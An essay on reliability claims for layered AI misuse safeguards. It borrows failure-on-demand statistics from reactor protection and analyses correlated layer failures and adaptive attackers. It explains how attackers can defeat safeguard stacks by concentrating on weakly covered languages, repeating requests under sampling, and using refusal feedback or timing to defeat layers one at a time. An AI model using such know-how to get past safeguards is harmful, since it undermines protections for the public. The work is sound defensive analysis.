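# Probability-of-failure claims for AI safeguards under attack

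## What a probability of failure on demand claims, and for which inputs

Safety engineers state the reliability of a protection system as its probability of failure on demand, or pfd. A protection system acts only when something goes wrong with the equipment it guards. The standard example is the shutdown system of a nuclear reactor, which monitors temperatures, pressures and flow rates, and must stop the reactor and keep it stopped if the readings become dangerous. Each occasion when it must do this is a demand. A pfd of 10⁻³ means that the system fails, on average, on one demand in a thousand.

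AI developers have a similar problem. Their safeguards are meant to stop people from using a model for cyberattacks or weapons work, and must act on the occasional harmful request among a great many harmless ones. A claim such as "fails on one harmful request in a thousand" would help a company decide whether to release a model, and help a regulator check that decision. In reactor engineering, such claims hold only under certain conditions, and for AI those conditions matter more than the arithmetic.

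### Demands and the operational profile

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) represents each possible demand as a point in a space. A point covers the complete demand, including how the sensor readings change over time. The software handles most points correctly, and the rest form its failure set. Software does not wear out, so a program that fails on some input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. The randomness is in which demand comes next, and it is described by the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets in use.

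The definition of the pfd follows directly:

pfd = Σ P(x) · θ(x), summed over all demands x

Here P(x) is the chance that the next demand is x, and θ(x) is the chance that the system fails when x arrives. For a fixed, deterministic program, θ(x) is either 0 or 1, and the pfd is the total probability of the demands on which it fails. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. Its θ(x) can therefore lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

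The table illustrates this with numbers from an invented example of two programs and five possible demands, given in the review by Littlewood and colleagues.

| Demand | Chance of being the next demand | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.99 | works | works |
| x₂ | 0.001 | fails | works |
| x₃ | 0.004 | works | fails |
| x₄ | 0.0045 | fails | fails |
| x₅ | 0.0005 | works | works |

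Program A fails on x₂ and x₄, so its pfd is 0.001 + 0.0045 = 0.0055. Program B has a pfd of 0.0085. If the plant changes so that x₄ makes up half of all demands, both programs will fail on at least half of all demands, even though their code is unchanged. A pfd therefore describes a program in a particular environment, and the claim is incomplete if that environment isn't named.

### What a test without failures can show

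Nobody can write out such a table for a real system, because nobody knows the failure set, so engineers have to estimate the pfd by testing. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) describe the assessment of the software in a reactor's primary protection system, in which one of them took part. The target was a pfd of 10⁻³, which was fairly modest because other defences stood behind the software, including a simple secondary system that contained no software. The plan was to run 5,000 realistic demands, generated by the utility's simulator, and to see no failures.

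The number comes from a short argument. If the true pfd is p and demands are independent, the chance of getting through n demands without a failure is (1−p)ⁿ. A system with a pfd of 10⁻³ or worse would therefore survive n demands with a probability of at most 0.999ⁿ. Once n is large enough to push that below 1%, an assessor who sees no failures can reject "10⁻³ or worse" at the 99% level. In general, after n demands without failure, the classical confidence that the pfd lies below p is

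1 − (1−p)ⁿ

and for p = 10⁻³ this reaches 99% at n = 4,603. A Bayesian assessor who starts out treating every value of the pfd as equally likely needs 4,602. For other targets the requirement is close to 4.6 divided by p, which gives about 46,000 demands for 10⁻⁴ and 4.6 million for 10⁻⁶.

A system that passes the test may still have a pfd above 10⁻³. Littlewood and Wright warn that 99% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³ does not justify treating the pfd as 10⁻³, because the remaining 1% covers everything from a slightly higher pfd to a useless system. Strigini and Littlewood (1997) write in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a manual for suppliers of the European Space Agency, that a system that has run for some period without failing has, on that evidence alone, only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length.

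A system that fails a 4,603-demand test and retakes it after each fix will eventually pass by luck, whatever its true pfd. Littlewood and Wright propose a Bayesian rule that counts the earlier failure as evidence. Under this rule, if the system fails on its 1,000th demand, the repaired version has to get through another 5,635 without a failure, which is more than the original test required.

All of this takes four things for granted:

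- The system under test is frozen, and it is the same system that goes into use.
- The test inputs come from the profile of actual use.
- Demands are independent of one another.
- Whoever judges the test notices every failure.

The requirement for a frozen system is strict because a repair can introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how bad that fault might be. A cautious assessor therefore treats repaired software as new and restarts the count. The stopping rules relax this requirement a little by explicitly leaving out the chance that a fix makes the software worse.

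All parties accepted that the reactor engineers' simulator produced demands with the right frequencies, but elsewhere the demand profile is much harder to get right. According to Strigini and Littlewood, errors in the profile can in theory put the estimate anywhere between 0 and 1, and forecasts of how people will use a new system are often wrong because users take up new functions in unforeseen ways. They add that a small absolute error may matter little for a claim of 10⁻³ but invalidate a claim of 10⁻⁶. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out what one can still claim when the test profile differs from the real one.

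Independence is plausible for a reactor because months may pass between demands, and both plant and software return to a normal state in between. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give these circumstances as the ones where the assumption makes sense. They also collect reasons to doubt it in other settings. An aircraft in rough weather meets one difficult input after another, and a program that has failed once may carry a corrupted internal state into the next run. Failures then come in clusters, and an assessor who treats the test runs as independent will tend to overestimate the system's reliability. Independent trials remain a common working model. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, use it but note that small departures from it can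 change the result considerably.

The last condition matters because the test depends on observing zero failures, so a single failure that the judge overlooks invalidates it. For a reactor, the judge must decide whether the shutdown happened as it should, and the parties agreed that they could decide this correctly every time.

### Two channels, and the temptation to multiply

Testing becomes impractical at a probability of failure on demand of around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, so engineers use redundancy to make systems more reliable. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, two channels monitor the plant, each with its own sensors and computer, and either can trigger a shutdown on its own. The system fails only when both channels fail on the same demand.

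Multiplying the pfds of two channels gives the correct combined pfd only if the channels fail independently, which means that a failure of one leaves the odds for the other unchanged. In that case, two channels with a pfd of 10⁻³ each would give 10⁻⁶, and testing would take a few thousand demands per channel instead of the 4.6 million.

The five-demand table shows how far off the product can be. If programs A and B are the two channels, both fail on x₄, which arrives with probability 0.0045. Multiplying their pfds gives 0.0055 × 0.0085, or about 0.00005, so the pair's actual pfd is nearly a hundred times the product. The difference between the two figures is the covariance of the channels' failures. The demand x₄ is the pair's joint failure region, the set of inputs that every channel misses. Adding B to A lowers the pfd only from 0.0055 to 0.0045, a much smaller improvement than the one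 calculated by multiplying.

In the best-known experiment on the question, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. They found overwhelming evidence that the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three versions that decided by majority were still, on average, about ten times as reliable as a single version.

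Engineers can allow for shared failures by adding a term for them. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, works through a system with a complicated main channel and a very simple backup. It gives the chance of system failure as C + (1−C) · P_A · P_B, where C is the probability of a common cause that defeats both channels, P_A is the main channel's pfd and P_B is the probability that the backup contains any flaw. The example sets P_A and P_B to 10⁻³ and C to 10⁻⁵, the lowest claim that British nuclear practice allows, which gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Nearly all of that is C, so improving either channel would hardly change it.

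Researchers have since applied the probability of failure on demand to machine learning, where the same difficulty arises. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the measure for neural networks in protective roles. How reliable each of two channels must be for the pair to reach a target remains an open problem in that paper, because a "hard" demand is likely to make both fail.

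### A stack of AI safeguards

The safeguards on a current AI model are much like a protection system with more than two channels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July 2026, describes four layers. Training teaches the model to refuse. Activation classifiers, small programs that read the model's internal state while it writes, can interrupt an unsafe answer. For certain conversations, a further scan blocks unsafe output in real time. Automated systems also search across conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal. In biology, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* adds human reviewers and account suspension. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has similar layers. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, and later analysis of misuse patterns, and acknowledges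 that none of these is a perfect defence alone.

The parts correspond roughly as follows.

| Reactor protection | AI safeguards |
|---|---|
| The plant enters a dangerous state (a demand) | A user makes a harmful request |
| Sensor readings | The conversation, the emerging answer, the model's internal state |
| A channel | A safeguard |
| Two channels, either of which can act | A stack, any layer of which can act |
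| Shutdown | A refusal, a blocked answer, a closed account |
| The mix of plant faults | The mix of harmful requests |
| The simulator | Test prompts or replayed traffic |
| The judge of each test | A human or automated grader |
| A needless shutdown | A false refusal |

A pfd does not account for the last row, so a safeguard that blocks everything has a pfd of zero. Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to stop many requests that were probably innocent in exchange for fewer misses. Any failure rate for a safeguard is incomplete without the matching rate of false refusals.

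Two of the conditions behind the zero-failure test are hard to meet here even without an attack. The first is that the system must not change. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and within weeks Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In August the company also changed the biology safeguards, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Both changes were sensible, but a reactor assessor would have discarded the test record and started again after each one.

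The other is the judge. Whether an answer gave an attacker real help is often a matter of opinion, unlike whether a reactor shut down, and there are so many answers that a program has to classify them. OpenAI acknowledges that its automatic labels may lack precision, especially for rare behaviour, and a claim of 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ is about rare failures.

### A query, a conversation or a campaign

The table's first row omits a harder problem, which is deciding what counts as one demand. Everyone can agree on when a reactor demand begins and ends, but a harmful request may be a single message, a conversation in which the user rephrases the question twenty times, or a campaign of several weeks over many conversations and accounts, with the pieces put together afterwards.

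The pfd depends heavily on whether a demand is a query, a conversation or a campaign. Suppose a stack misses one harmful query in a thousand and the attempts are independent. The pfd is then 0.1% per query, 1 − 0.999²⁰ or about 2% for a conversation with twenty attempts, and about 63% for a campaign of a thousand attempts. If instead the attempts all succeed or all fail together, because they are near-copies of one another, the campaign figure is only 0.1%. The same query rate can therefore give campaign rates that differ more than six-hundredfold, depending on how alike the attempts are.

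Some safeguards reduce the pfd at only one of these scales. An account ban stops later messages from that account, but not the message that triggered it, whose answer the user may already have. If the developer closes the account after ten blocked attempts, the attacker in the example has about a 1% chance of success instead of 63%, provided that opening another account is difficult. The ban does not change the pfd per query.

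Published figures already mix these units. To forecast how GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, would behave in use, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and graded the results. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy. Because the inputs are a sample of real traffic, this is the system card's closest equivalent to a test on an operational profile. It is not a pfd, because nearly all of the turns are innocent. If one turn in a thousand were a real demand, and all the violations fell on those turns, the model would have failed on 8.6% of demands. The figure also covers only the model's own output, without the outer layers.

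Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI measures an automated attacker by its successes relative to the number of queries to the defending model. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, it uses multi-turn conversations and reports how often the defence holds in the worst case as the attacker's budget grows. Each measure is reasonable for its purpose, but converting one into another requires knowing how attempts depend on each other. The figure of 8.6 in 100,000 is therefore not directly comparable with a jailbreak score.

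Reliability engineers met a milder form of this problem long ago. Strigini and Littlewood advise choosing a unit long enough for successive units to be independent in real operation. For a spacecraft whose operations depend heavily on one another, that unit is the whole mission. By the same reasoning, the proper unit for a determined misuser is the whole campaign, because each message depends on the reply to the one before. This makes testing much harder. To have 99% confidence in a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ per campaign, a developer would need to run 4,603 independent campaigns without a single attacker success. A computer can easily send 4,603 queries, but each campaign would have to be run with the patience and skill of a real attacker.

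### Ten weak layers instead of one strong one

Direct testing takes so many resources that the multiplication argument becomes attractive again. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give its simplest form for AI. Suppose safety depends on one technique that fails with probability 0.01, and it is replaced with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. Harm now requires all ten to fail at once. If they fail independently, the probability of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, it is 0.1, ten times higher than with the single technique.

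Those two answers differ by nine orders of magnitude, and knowing the failure rates of the individual layers doesn't narrow the range. Dung and Mai doubt that the true probability is near the favourable end. They compared seven alignment techniques (methods meant to make an AI system itself behave safely) against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions. The techniques that take the fewest resources to apply, such as training on human ratings of a model's answers, shared almost all of them.

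Their comparison is theoretical, with mostly yes-or-no entries and no measured correlation. It also concerns the behaviour of AI systems, whereas misuse safeguards have to deal with the behaviour of users. But the same arithmetic applies to misuse safeguards, and so does the worry that layers could fail together. One company often builds all the layers of a stack, and if it trains them on overlapping examples of misuse, they may well miss the same unfamiliar input.

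In a reactor, the demands come from physical events. A pump doesn't fail in a way chosen to produce the one pattern of readings that both channels misread, and nobody picks a different pattern after the first shutdown. Someone trying to get past an AI model's safeguards may choose inputs in both of these ways. The zero-failure test needs a frozen system, inputs from a known profile, independent demands and a judge who notices every failure. Which of these conditions does an attacker break?

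## What probability theory says when an attacker chooses the inputs

An attacker breaks two of the four conditions behind the zero-failure test. The inputs no longer come from a known profile, because the attacker picks them, and the demands are no longer independent, because each attempt builds on the response to the last one. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability is still useful here, and their equations also help show its limits.

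### Deliberate attacks, unpredictable arrivals

Littlewood and Strigini argue that attacks can be treated as chance events, though security engineers often object that attacks are deliberate. Twenty years earlier, engineers had objected similarly to reliability figures for software because software failures were "systematic". They overlooked that the next input is random. "Systematic" describes how a fault causes a failure, not when failures occur.

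Deliberate attacks can also be described with probability. Attackers know their goals but have incomplete knowledge of the system. The owner may know the system better, but doesn't know who will attack it, when, or how. New kinds of intrusion therefore arrive unpredictably to the owner, and it makes sense to ask for the mean time to the first one, as an engineer asks for a pump's mean time to failure.

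Littlewood and Strigini point out that this argument covers only novel intrusions. Once somebody has found a hole, intruders may use it intensively until the owner closes it. The failure rate per demand then depends on how heavily they use it, as an invented example shows. Suppose attackers take 100 days on average to find a hole, and the owner closes it five days later. While searching, they make 10 attempts a day, all of which fail. While the hole is open, they make 1,000 a day, all of which succeed. The hole is open less than 5% of the time, yet 5,000 of every 6,000 attempts succeed. If word of the hole spreads less widely and they make only 10 attempts a day throughout, under 5% succeed, even though the system and the time it takes to find a hole are the same.

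### When two detectors miss the same attack

Littlewood and Strigini's main example is a pair of intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network for signs of an attack. The owner runs both, and an alarm from either counts as a detection. Misuse safeguards on an AI model work the same way, so the mathematics applies directly to them.

For a particular attack x, let θ_A(x) be the chance that detector A misses it, and θ_B(x) the chance that B does. Let Q_A and Q_B be the averages of these over all attacks, weighted by how often each attack occurs. The model assumes that on any one attack the two detectors miss independently. Even so, they do not miss independently on the next, unknown attack:

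P(both miss) = Σ P(x) · θ_A(x) · θ_B(x) = Q_A · Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if each detector tends to catch what the other misses. In some experiments with software, the covariance was much larger than the product.

Why positive covariance is so common becomes clear from a result that Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, take from earlier work and extend. Two teams write versions of the same program, using the same methods and never communicating. Here θ(x) is the chance that a team produces a program that fails on demand x. On average over the programs they might write, the probability that both versions fail is

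(average pfd)² + Var(θ)

A variance cannot be negative, and this one is zero only if every demand is equally hard. If some demands are harder than others, versions built by two isolated teams will on average fail together more often than the product of their failure probabilities. If the teams use different methods, a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. It is then possible in principle that the two versions never fail together, even though both have faults. All of these results treat the demand profile as "fixed and given", an assumption that does not hold when an attacker chooses the demands.

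Nobody can know θ for every possible attack, but an owner can often estimate how well a detector does against a type of attack. Littlewood and Strigini therefore rewrite the equation by category, where P(i) is the share of attacks in category i and Q_A|i is A's average miss rate within it:

P(both miss) = Σ P(i) · [Q_A|i · Q_B|i + cov_i(θ_A, θ_B)]

The covariance inside a category vanishes if at least one detector is equally likely to miss every attack in it. Narrow categories make this more plausible, so the paper recommends splitting them by conditions of use as well, for example into attacks under heavy and light network traffic. An owner who distrusts the assumption can fall back on an upper bound:

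P(both miss) ≤ Σ P(i) · min(Q_A|i, Q_B|i)

This holds whatever the dependence between the detectors, since the pair can't miss more often than its better member does.

The covariance depends partly on how designers make two defences different, and Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three approaches. With *separation*, designers keep the defences apart, using different teams, hosts or power supplies, and hope that nothing affects both. This can at best make the defences independent, and it rarely does. With *forced diversity*, designers require the defences to work in different ways, which makes negative covariance possible but doesn't ensure it. With *tailored diversity*, which requires more knowledge, designers find out which attacks get past one defence and make the other especially strong against those. Most of the security proposals that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed used separation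 or forced diversity, and none tailored its defences to particular threats. For AI safeguards, separation might mean using classifiers from two companies. Forced diversity might mean using a classifier that reads text alongside a probe that reads the model's internal state. Tailored diversity would mean training the probe on requests that the classifier is known to let through.

### An example with three kinds of attack

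The following figures are invented. Harmful requests come in three categories: plain requests, requests framed as fiction, and requests in languages that the safeguards handle badly. Within each category, safeguards A and B miss independently.

| Category | Share of attacks | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Fiction | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
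| Rare languages | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Whole mix | 1 | 0.032 | 0.0139 | 0.00227 |

Multiplying the two average miss rates, 0.032 and 0.0139, gives about 0.00044. The true joint miss rate is 0.00227, about five times as high, and most of it comes from rare-language requests, which make up only 1% of attacks. The upper bound is 0.0139, B's own miss rate, because B is at least as good as A in every category. From that bound alone, an owner couldn't show that adding A to B reduced the miss rate.

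A third safeguard, C, could replace B. It misses 0.1 of plain requests, 0.01 of fiction and 0.05 of rare-language requests. On its own C is much worse than B, with an average miss rate of 0.0914. Yet A and C together miss only 0.00133 of the mix, less than A and B do, because C is strong where A is weak. This joint miss rate is less than half the product of A's and C's average miss rates, so the covariance is negative. The example illustrates why Littlewood and Strigini warn against simply buying the two detectors that do best individually.

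### From an average to a maximum

All of these figures depend on the shares in the second column, which attackers choose. An attacker who knows or guesses that the safeguards handle some languages badly will send only inputs in those languages, and will get past both A and B with a probability of 0.2 per try. The chance of at least one success in ten independent tries is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Using the average of 0.00227 per try instead would give about 2%.

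In general, P(both miss) is a weighted average of the miss rates for individual attacks. An attacker who can set the weights will put all of the weight on the largest:

worst-case P(both miss) = max over x of θ_A(x) · θ_B(x)

The two pairs of safeguards compare as follows.

| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the two averages | 0.00044 | 0.0029 |
| Joint miss rate on the original mix | 0.00227 | 0.00133 |
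| Upper bound by category | 0.0139 | 0.0104 |
| Joint miss rate in the worst category | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| Chance of success in ten tries there | 89% | 22% |

On the original mix, A and C have a modest advantage over A and B. Against an attacker who concentrates on the worst category, A and C's joint miss rate is one eighth of A and B's. Tailored diversity therefore matters more under attack than when inputs occur naturally, because it lowers the highest joint miss rate across categories.

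Correlation is a smaller part of the problem than the first equation suggests. The example assumes that A and B have no covariance when all attacks are rare-language requests, so the product rule correctly gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The rule was wrong for the original mix because the attacks differed in difficulty. Under a concentrated attack, the error comes from using miss rates from a different mix. Correcting for correlation doesn't fix this, because correlation also depends on the mix. Researchers can measure it only on a particular set of attacks, and the measurements in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), for example, involved no adaptive adversary. The identity would be limited even with perfect measurements. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that it applies to safeguards that receive the same inputs and does not predict what an adversary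 achieves against the assembled stack.

The figure of 0.2 is an average over a category. If the safeguards are deterministic, a fifth of rare-language requests get past both of them every time and the rest never do. The 89% is then the chance of finding a request that works within ten random draws, and an attacker who finds one can reuse it and succeed every time. The worst-case probability of failure on demand for a deterministic stack is 0 if the joint failure region is empty and 1 otherwise, so making the region a thousand times smaller without emptying it leaves the worst case at 1.

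Nobody can show that the joint failure region of a practical AI stack is empty, since there are too many possible inputs to check. The starting assumption should therefore be a worst-case pfd of 1, which doesn't distinguish a good stack from a bad one. The remaining quantity to measure is how much effort an attacker needs to find the region.

### Repeating the same request

When the model or its safeguards behave partly at random, the easiest way for an attacker to search is to repeat the same attempt. If each try independently succeeds with probability θ, the chance of at least one success in N tries is 1 − (1−θ)ᴺ.

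It would be wrong to put the average θ into this formula, because requests differ in difficulty. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let θ vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two shape parameters, α and β. For large N, the expected share of requests that an attacker has broken after N tries each is then approximately

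1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of requests that still hold out shrinks as a power of N, which is much slower than the exponential decline for a single θ.

The paper uses α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation, which gives an average success chance of 9% per try. If every request had exactly that chance, 99.99% of requests would succeed within 100 tries. With the Beta distribution, about 74% succeed within 100 tries and about 89% within 1,000. An attacker who needs answers to particular requests therefore gains less from repetition than if every request had a 9% chance, because some requests hardly ever succeed. An attacker who needs an answer to any one of several requests gains more, because they can drop the hard ones.

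Single-try figures can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Feng and colleagues compared two attack methods against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The one that makes small changes to the text of a request did worse on a single try but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. Their forecasting method uses 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error of less than two percentage points. But the fitted α and β are specific to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so changing the requests may change the forecasts.

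### Blind search and guided search

If the stack is deterministic, repeating a request is useless, and the attacker has to find a new input that works. The simplest way is to draw inputs at random until one gets through. Software testers do the same when they look for bugs, and Chen, Kuo and Merkel (2004) show in *On the statistical properties of the F-measure* that the number of random tests needed to reach the first failure follows a geometric distribution, so the average number of tries is 1/pfd.

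The pfd keeps its meaning against a blind attacker, but only if it refers to the distribution from which the attacker draws. That distribution may be very different from the developer's test set or ordinary harmful traffic. If the stack has a pfd of 10⁻³ on the attacker's distribution, the attacker needs 1,000 tries on average to succeed and has a 99% chance of succeeding within 4,603, the same number as in the zero-failure test.

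Failing inputs often lie close together, so a searcher can do a little better than drawing at random. *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (2008) examines how much testers could gain from assumptions about the shape, size and orientation of the failing regions. Simple arithmetic suggests that the gain is limited while the location is unknown. Suppose the failing inputs form a single block covering a fraction p of the space, and the searcher knows enough about its form to lay out test points that cannot all miss it. The search then takes at most 1/p tries, and on average about half the number that random drawing would take.

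Feedback can save an attacker far more tries than that. A combination lock with two dials of 1,000 positions each has a million combinations, but if each dial clicks at its correct position, a thief can set them one at a time and needs at most 2,000 tries. The same arithmetic applies to two safeguards that each let through one random try in a thousand, independently of the other. An attacker without feedback needs about a million tries on average to get past both. An attacker who can tell which safeguard blocked an attempt, and can keep whatever got past the first while varying the rest, needs on average about 1,000 tries to get past the first and about 1,000 more to get past the second.

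When an attacker can work through the layers one at a time, the expected number of tries is the sum of the tries needed for each layer rather than their product, and the gap widens with each added layer. If Dung and Mai's ten techniques, each failing with a probability of 0.1, were independent safeguards against misuse, a blind attacker would need ten billion tries on average. An attacker who could work through them one at a time would need about a hundred. Both calculations assume independence, so even a developer who had somehow shown that the layers fail independently could not use the product of their failure probabilities as a measure of security.

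Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar calculation for the 13 servers at the top level of the internet's address system. An attacker who must guess a good password for each server has 13 times the work of guessing one, but a back door common to all of them would let the attacker in with hardly any extra work. Having 13 servers can even be less secure than having one if corrupting any of them can subtly subvert the whole set, because the attacker has more places to start.

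Two things have to be true for the cost to fall all the way to the sum. The attacker must learn which layer blocked an attempt, and must be able to work on one layer without undoing the progress made on another. The second condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose that a change aimed at the second safeguard preserves the pass through the first with probability r. The expected cost is then

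1,000 + 1,000/r

This gives 2,000 tries for r = 1 and 11,000 for r = 0.1. The number of tries returns to about a million only when r falls to 0.001, where every change amounts to starting over.

Developers have some influence over both conditions. A stack reveals less if it gives the same refusal whichever layer acted, but hiding the source completely may be difficult. In *CivicShield*, a seven-layer design for protecting government chatbots, Patil (2026) notes that response times could reveal when an extra check has started, and that the pattern of refusals could reveal where the permitted topics end. Patil also describes an attacker who maps the defences over several sessions and then begins the real attack in a new one, where the record of suspicious behaviour is empty.

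These calculations of how many tries an attack needs assume idealised attackers. The same two miss rates are compatible with 2,000 tries or a million, a 500-fold difference. Experiments are needed to find where a real stack lies in that range.

### Common causes and correction formulas

One way to correct the product for shared failures is the common-cause term from reactor engineering. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed system of controls for high-impact generative AI, extends that formula to any number of layers. If γ is the largest probability of an event that may defeat every layer at once, and the layers otherwise miss independently with probabilities of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on, then

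P(all miss) ≤ γ + (1−γ) · ε₁ · ε₂ · … · εₙ

Like C in the reactor example, γ sets a floor on the failure probability that can be established. If the target is 10⁻³ and γ is 2 × 10⁻³, adding layers or improving the existing ones cannot establish the claim from these assumptions, so γ must be reduced. Eslamimehr takes this as a formal argument for using layers from different vendors, with different training data.

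*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of such a common cause. It calculates what gets through a stack by multiplying the layers' miss rates for each category of request, then lists ways the multiplication fails, one of which involves language. If the classifier on incoming requests cannot parse Telugu written in another script, the classifier on outgoing answers cannot parse it either, so miss rates measured in English are weak evidence about a deployment in India.

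For ordinary users in India, γ would be the share of harmful requests that happen to use such a transliteration. An attacker who knows about the gap can use it every time, which raises γ to 1 and makes the bound useless. Other common causes are harder to trigger. For example, an outside attacker may have no way to cause a server outage that disables every classifier, so γ keeps some of its meaning in that case, although a patient attacker could wait for an outage. Eslamimehr's threat model includes users who adapt their prompts, but the formula uses measured values for γ and the miss rates, so its result is only as reliable as the attacks used to measure them.

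CivicShield's formula shows more plainly what is missing. Patil estimates from the literature that a gradually escalating conversation gets past four of the layers with probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05. Their product is 0.00045. To allow for correlation, the paper interpolates between this product and the miss rate of the weakest layer:

P = P_independent^(1−ρ) · P_worst^ρ

where ρ runs from 0 for independence to 1 for complete correlation. With ρ = 0.7, which Patil treats as pessimistic, the formula gives about 4.3%. The paper's own table has 8.2%, so the table does not follow from the formula.

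Nothing in the formula represents an attacker. The layer rates are fixed, and ρ describes how the layers relate to one another. Even at ρ = 1, the result cannot exceed 30%, the estimated rate for the weakest layer, yet the same paper reports that adaptive attackers get past single-layer defences more than 90% of the time. Patil's estimate of common causes has a similar weakness. It puts their share at no more than 15% because roughly one of eight families of attack works regardless of how a layer detects things, but an attacker can choose that family every time.

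Patil does model an attacker elsewhere in the paper, using a score for each user that rises slowly with innocent messages and falls quickly with suspicious ones. The resulting limit on attack length assumes a fixed strategy, and Patil leaves the best adaptive strategy as an open problem. Patil also calls the interpolation a heuristic and says its estimates need empirical validation.

A reliability model can include an attacker. Popov (2017), in *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks*, models a successful attack as adding new failure regions to software, and applies this to the two-channel arrangement common in industrial protection systems. When the attacker synchronises the attacks on the two channels, the system's reliability can be more than ten times worse than when the attacks are independent. The channels are the same in both cases, so a formula that leaves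 out the attacker would give the same reliability for both.

### Can the defender's uncertainty supply the missing numbers?

A defender who takes the Bayesian view can reply that probabilities can express how strongly somebody believes something, as well as long-run frequencies. A developer who is unsure what attackers will do can then put probabilities on the possibilities and average over them. Littlewood and Strigini take this view because many of the events that matter in security happen only once.

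This approach works well for some purposes. Large crowds of casual vandals leave a lot of data, and forecasts of mass behaviour are often good. A probability model can also compare designs without precise inputs. In the example above, the pair A and C is better than A and B whenever there is more than about one rare-language request for every 194 plain ones. A developer may be confident that the ratio is above that threshold without knowing its exact value. Littlewood and Strigini value the approach because it can reach conclusions like this one, which hold for wide ranges of the inputs, and because an explicit model lets others see and dispute its assumptions. They say explicitly that they are not offering it as a way to predict how many attacks a particular system will miss.

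A developer who reports only the average pfd leaves out whether failures are likely to happen together. Suppose two developers each give their stack a subjective pfd of 1% for the next harmful request. The first believes that its stack misses each request independently with a probability of 1%. The second is 99% sure that nobody will find a way through its stack, but believes that if somebody does, everyone will use it and every request will succeed. Over 1,000 harmful requests, both developers expect ten to succeed. But the first stack is almost certain to fail at least once, while the second has a 99% chance of never failing and a 1% chance of failing every time. A government worried about a single catastrophic answer would much prefer the second stack, though an insurer worried about a thousand claims arriving together might prefer the first.

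Evidence also affects the two beliefs differently. A thousand requests, all blocked, would nearly rule out that the first stack misses 1% of them independently. The same result would be weak evidence about the second stack if the requests came from people who had not found the gap, because the uncertainty is whether someone will find it later.

A developer who uses a subjective average also tends to treat attackers' behaviour as fixed when the defences change. If the developer replaces B with C, attackers who had been relying on rare languages may move to something else. The category probabilities therefore have to be conditional on the stack in use, and a developer who uses the same probabilities to compare two stacks has assumed that attackers will not react. For one-off attacks by hostile governments, there is hardly any record from which to estimate such reactions, and Littlewood and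 Strigini consider statistical extrapolation close to impossible.

One remedy is to keep the doubtful part of the forecast visible. Eslamimehr does this for uncertainty about how severe a situation is: part of the weight goes to the best available forecast, and the remainder, ε, to the worst case. In terms of attacks, the miss rate becomes

(1−ε) · average + ε · maximum

where ε is the share of harmful requests that come from people who know the stack's weakest point. For safeguards A and B this gives 0.00227 if there are no such people, 0.0042 if they send 1% of harmful requests, and 0.022 if they send 10%. For a deterministic stack with any joint failure region at all, the maximum is 1, and the miss rate can't be lower than ε. A developer who claims a pfd of 10⁻³ for such a stack is therefore also claiming that at most one harmful request in a thousand comes from somebody who already knows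 a way through.

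## How older security fields have handled the same problem

Biometrics, terrorism risk analysis, industrial control and software security all started with probabilities designed for accidents or chance errors. Each field then had to decide whether to use them for deliberate attacks.

### Biometrics: separate tests for chance and for fakes

A biometric system compares a fingerprint, face or other trait with a stored record and accepts the person if the two are similar enough. Its best-known security figure is the false accept rate, the share of impostors it lets in. Testers usually measure this on "zero-effort" impostors, by comparing each volunteer's trait with the records of all the others. With 1,000 volunteers this gives 999,000 comparisons, but they are not independent because each volunteer appears in many of them.

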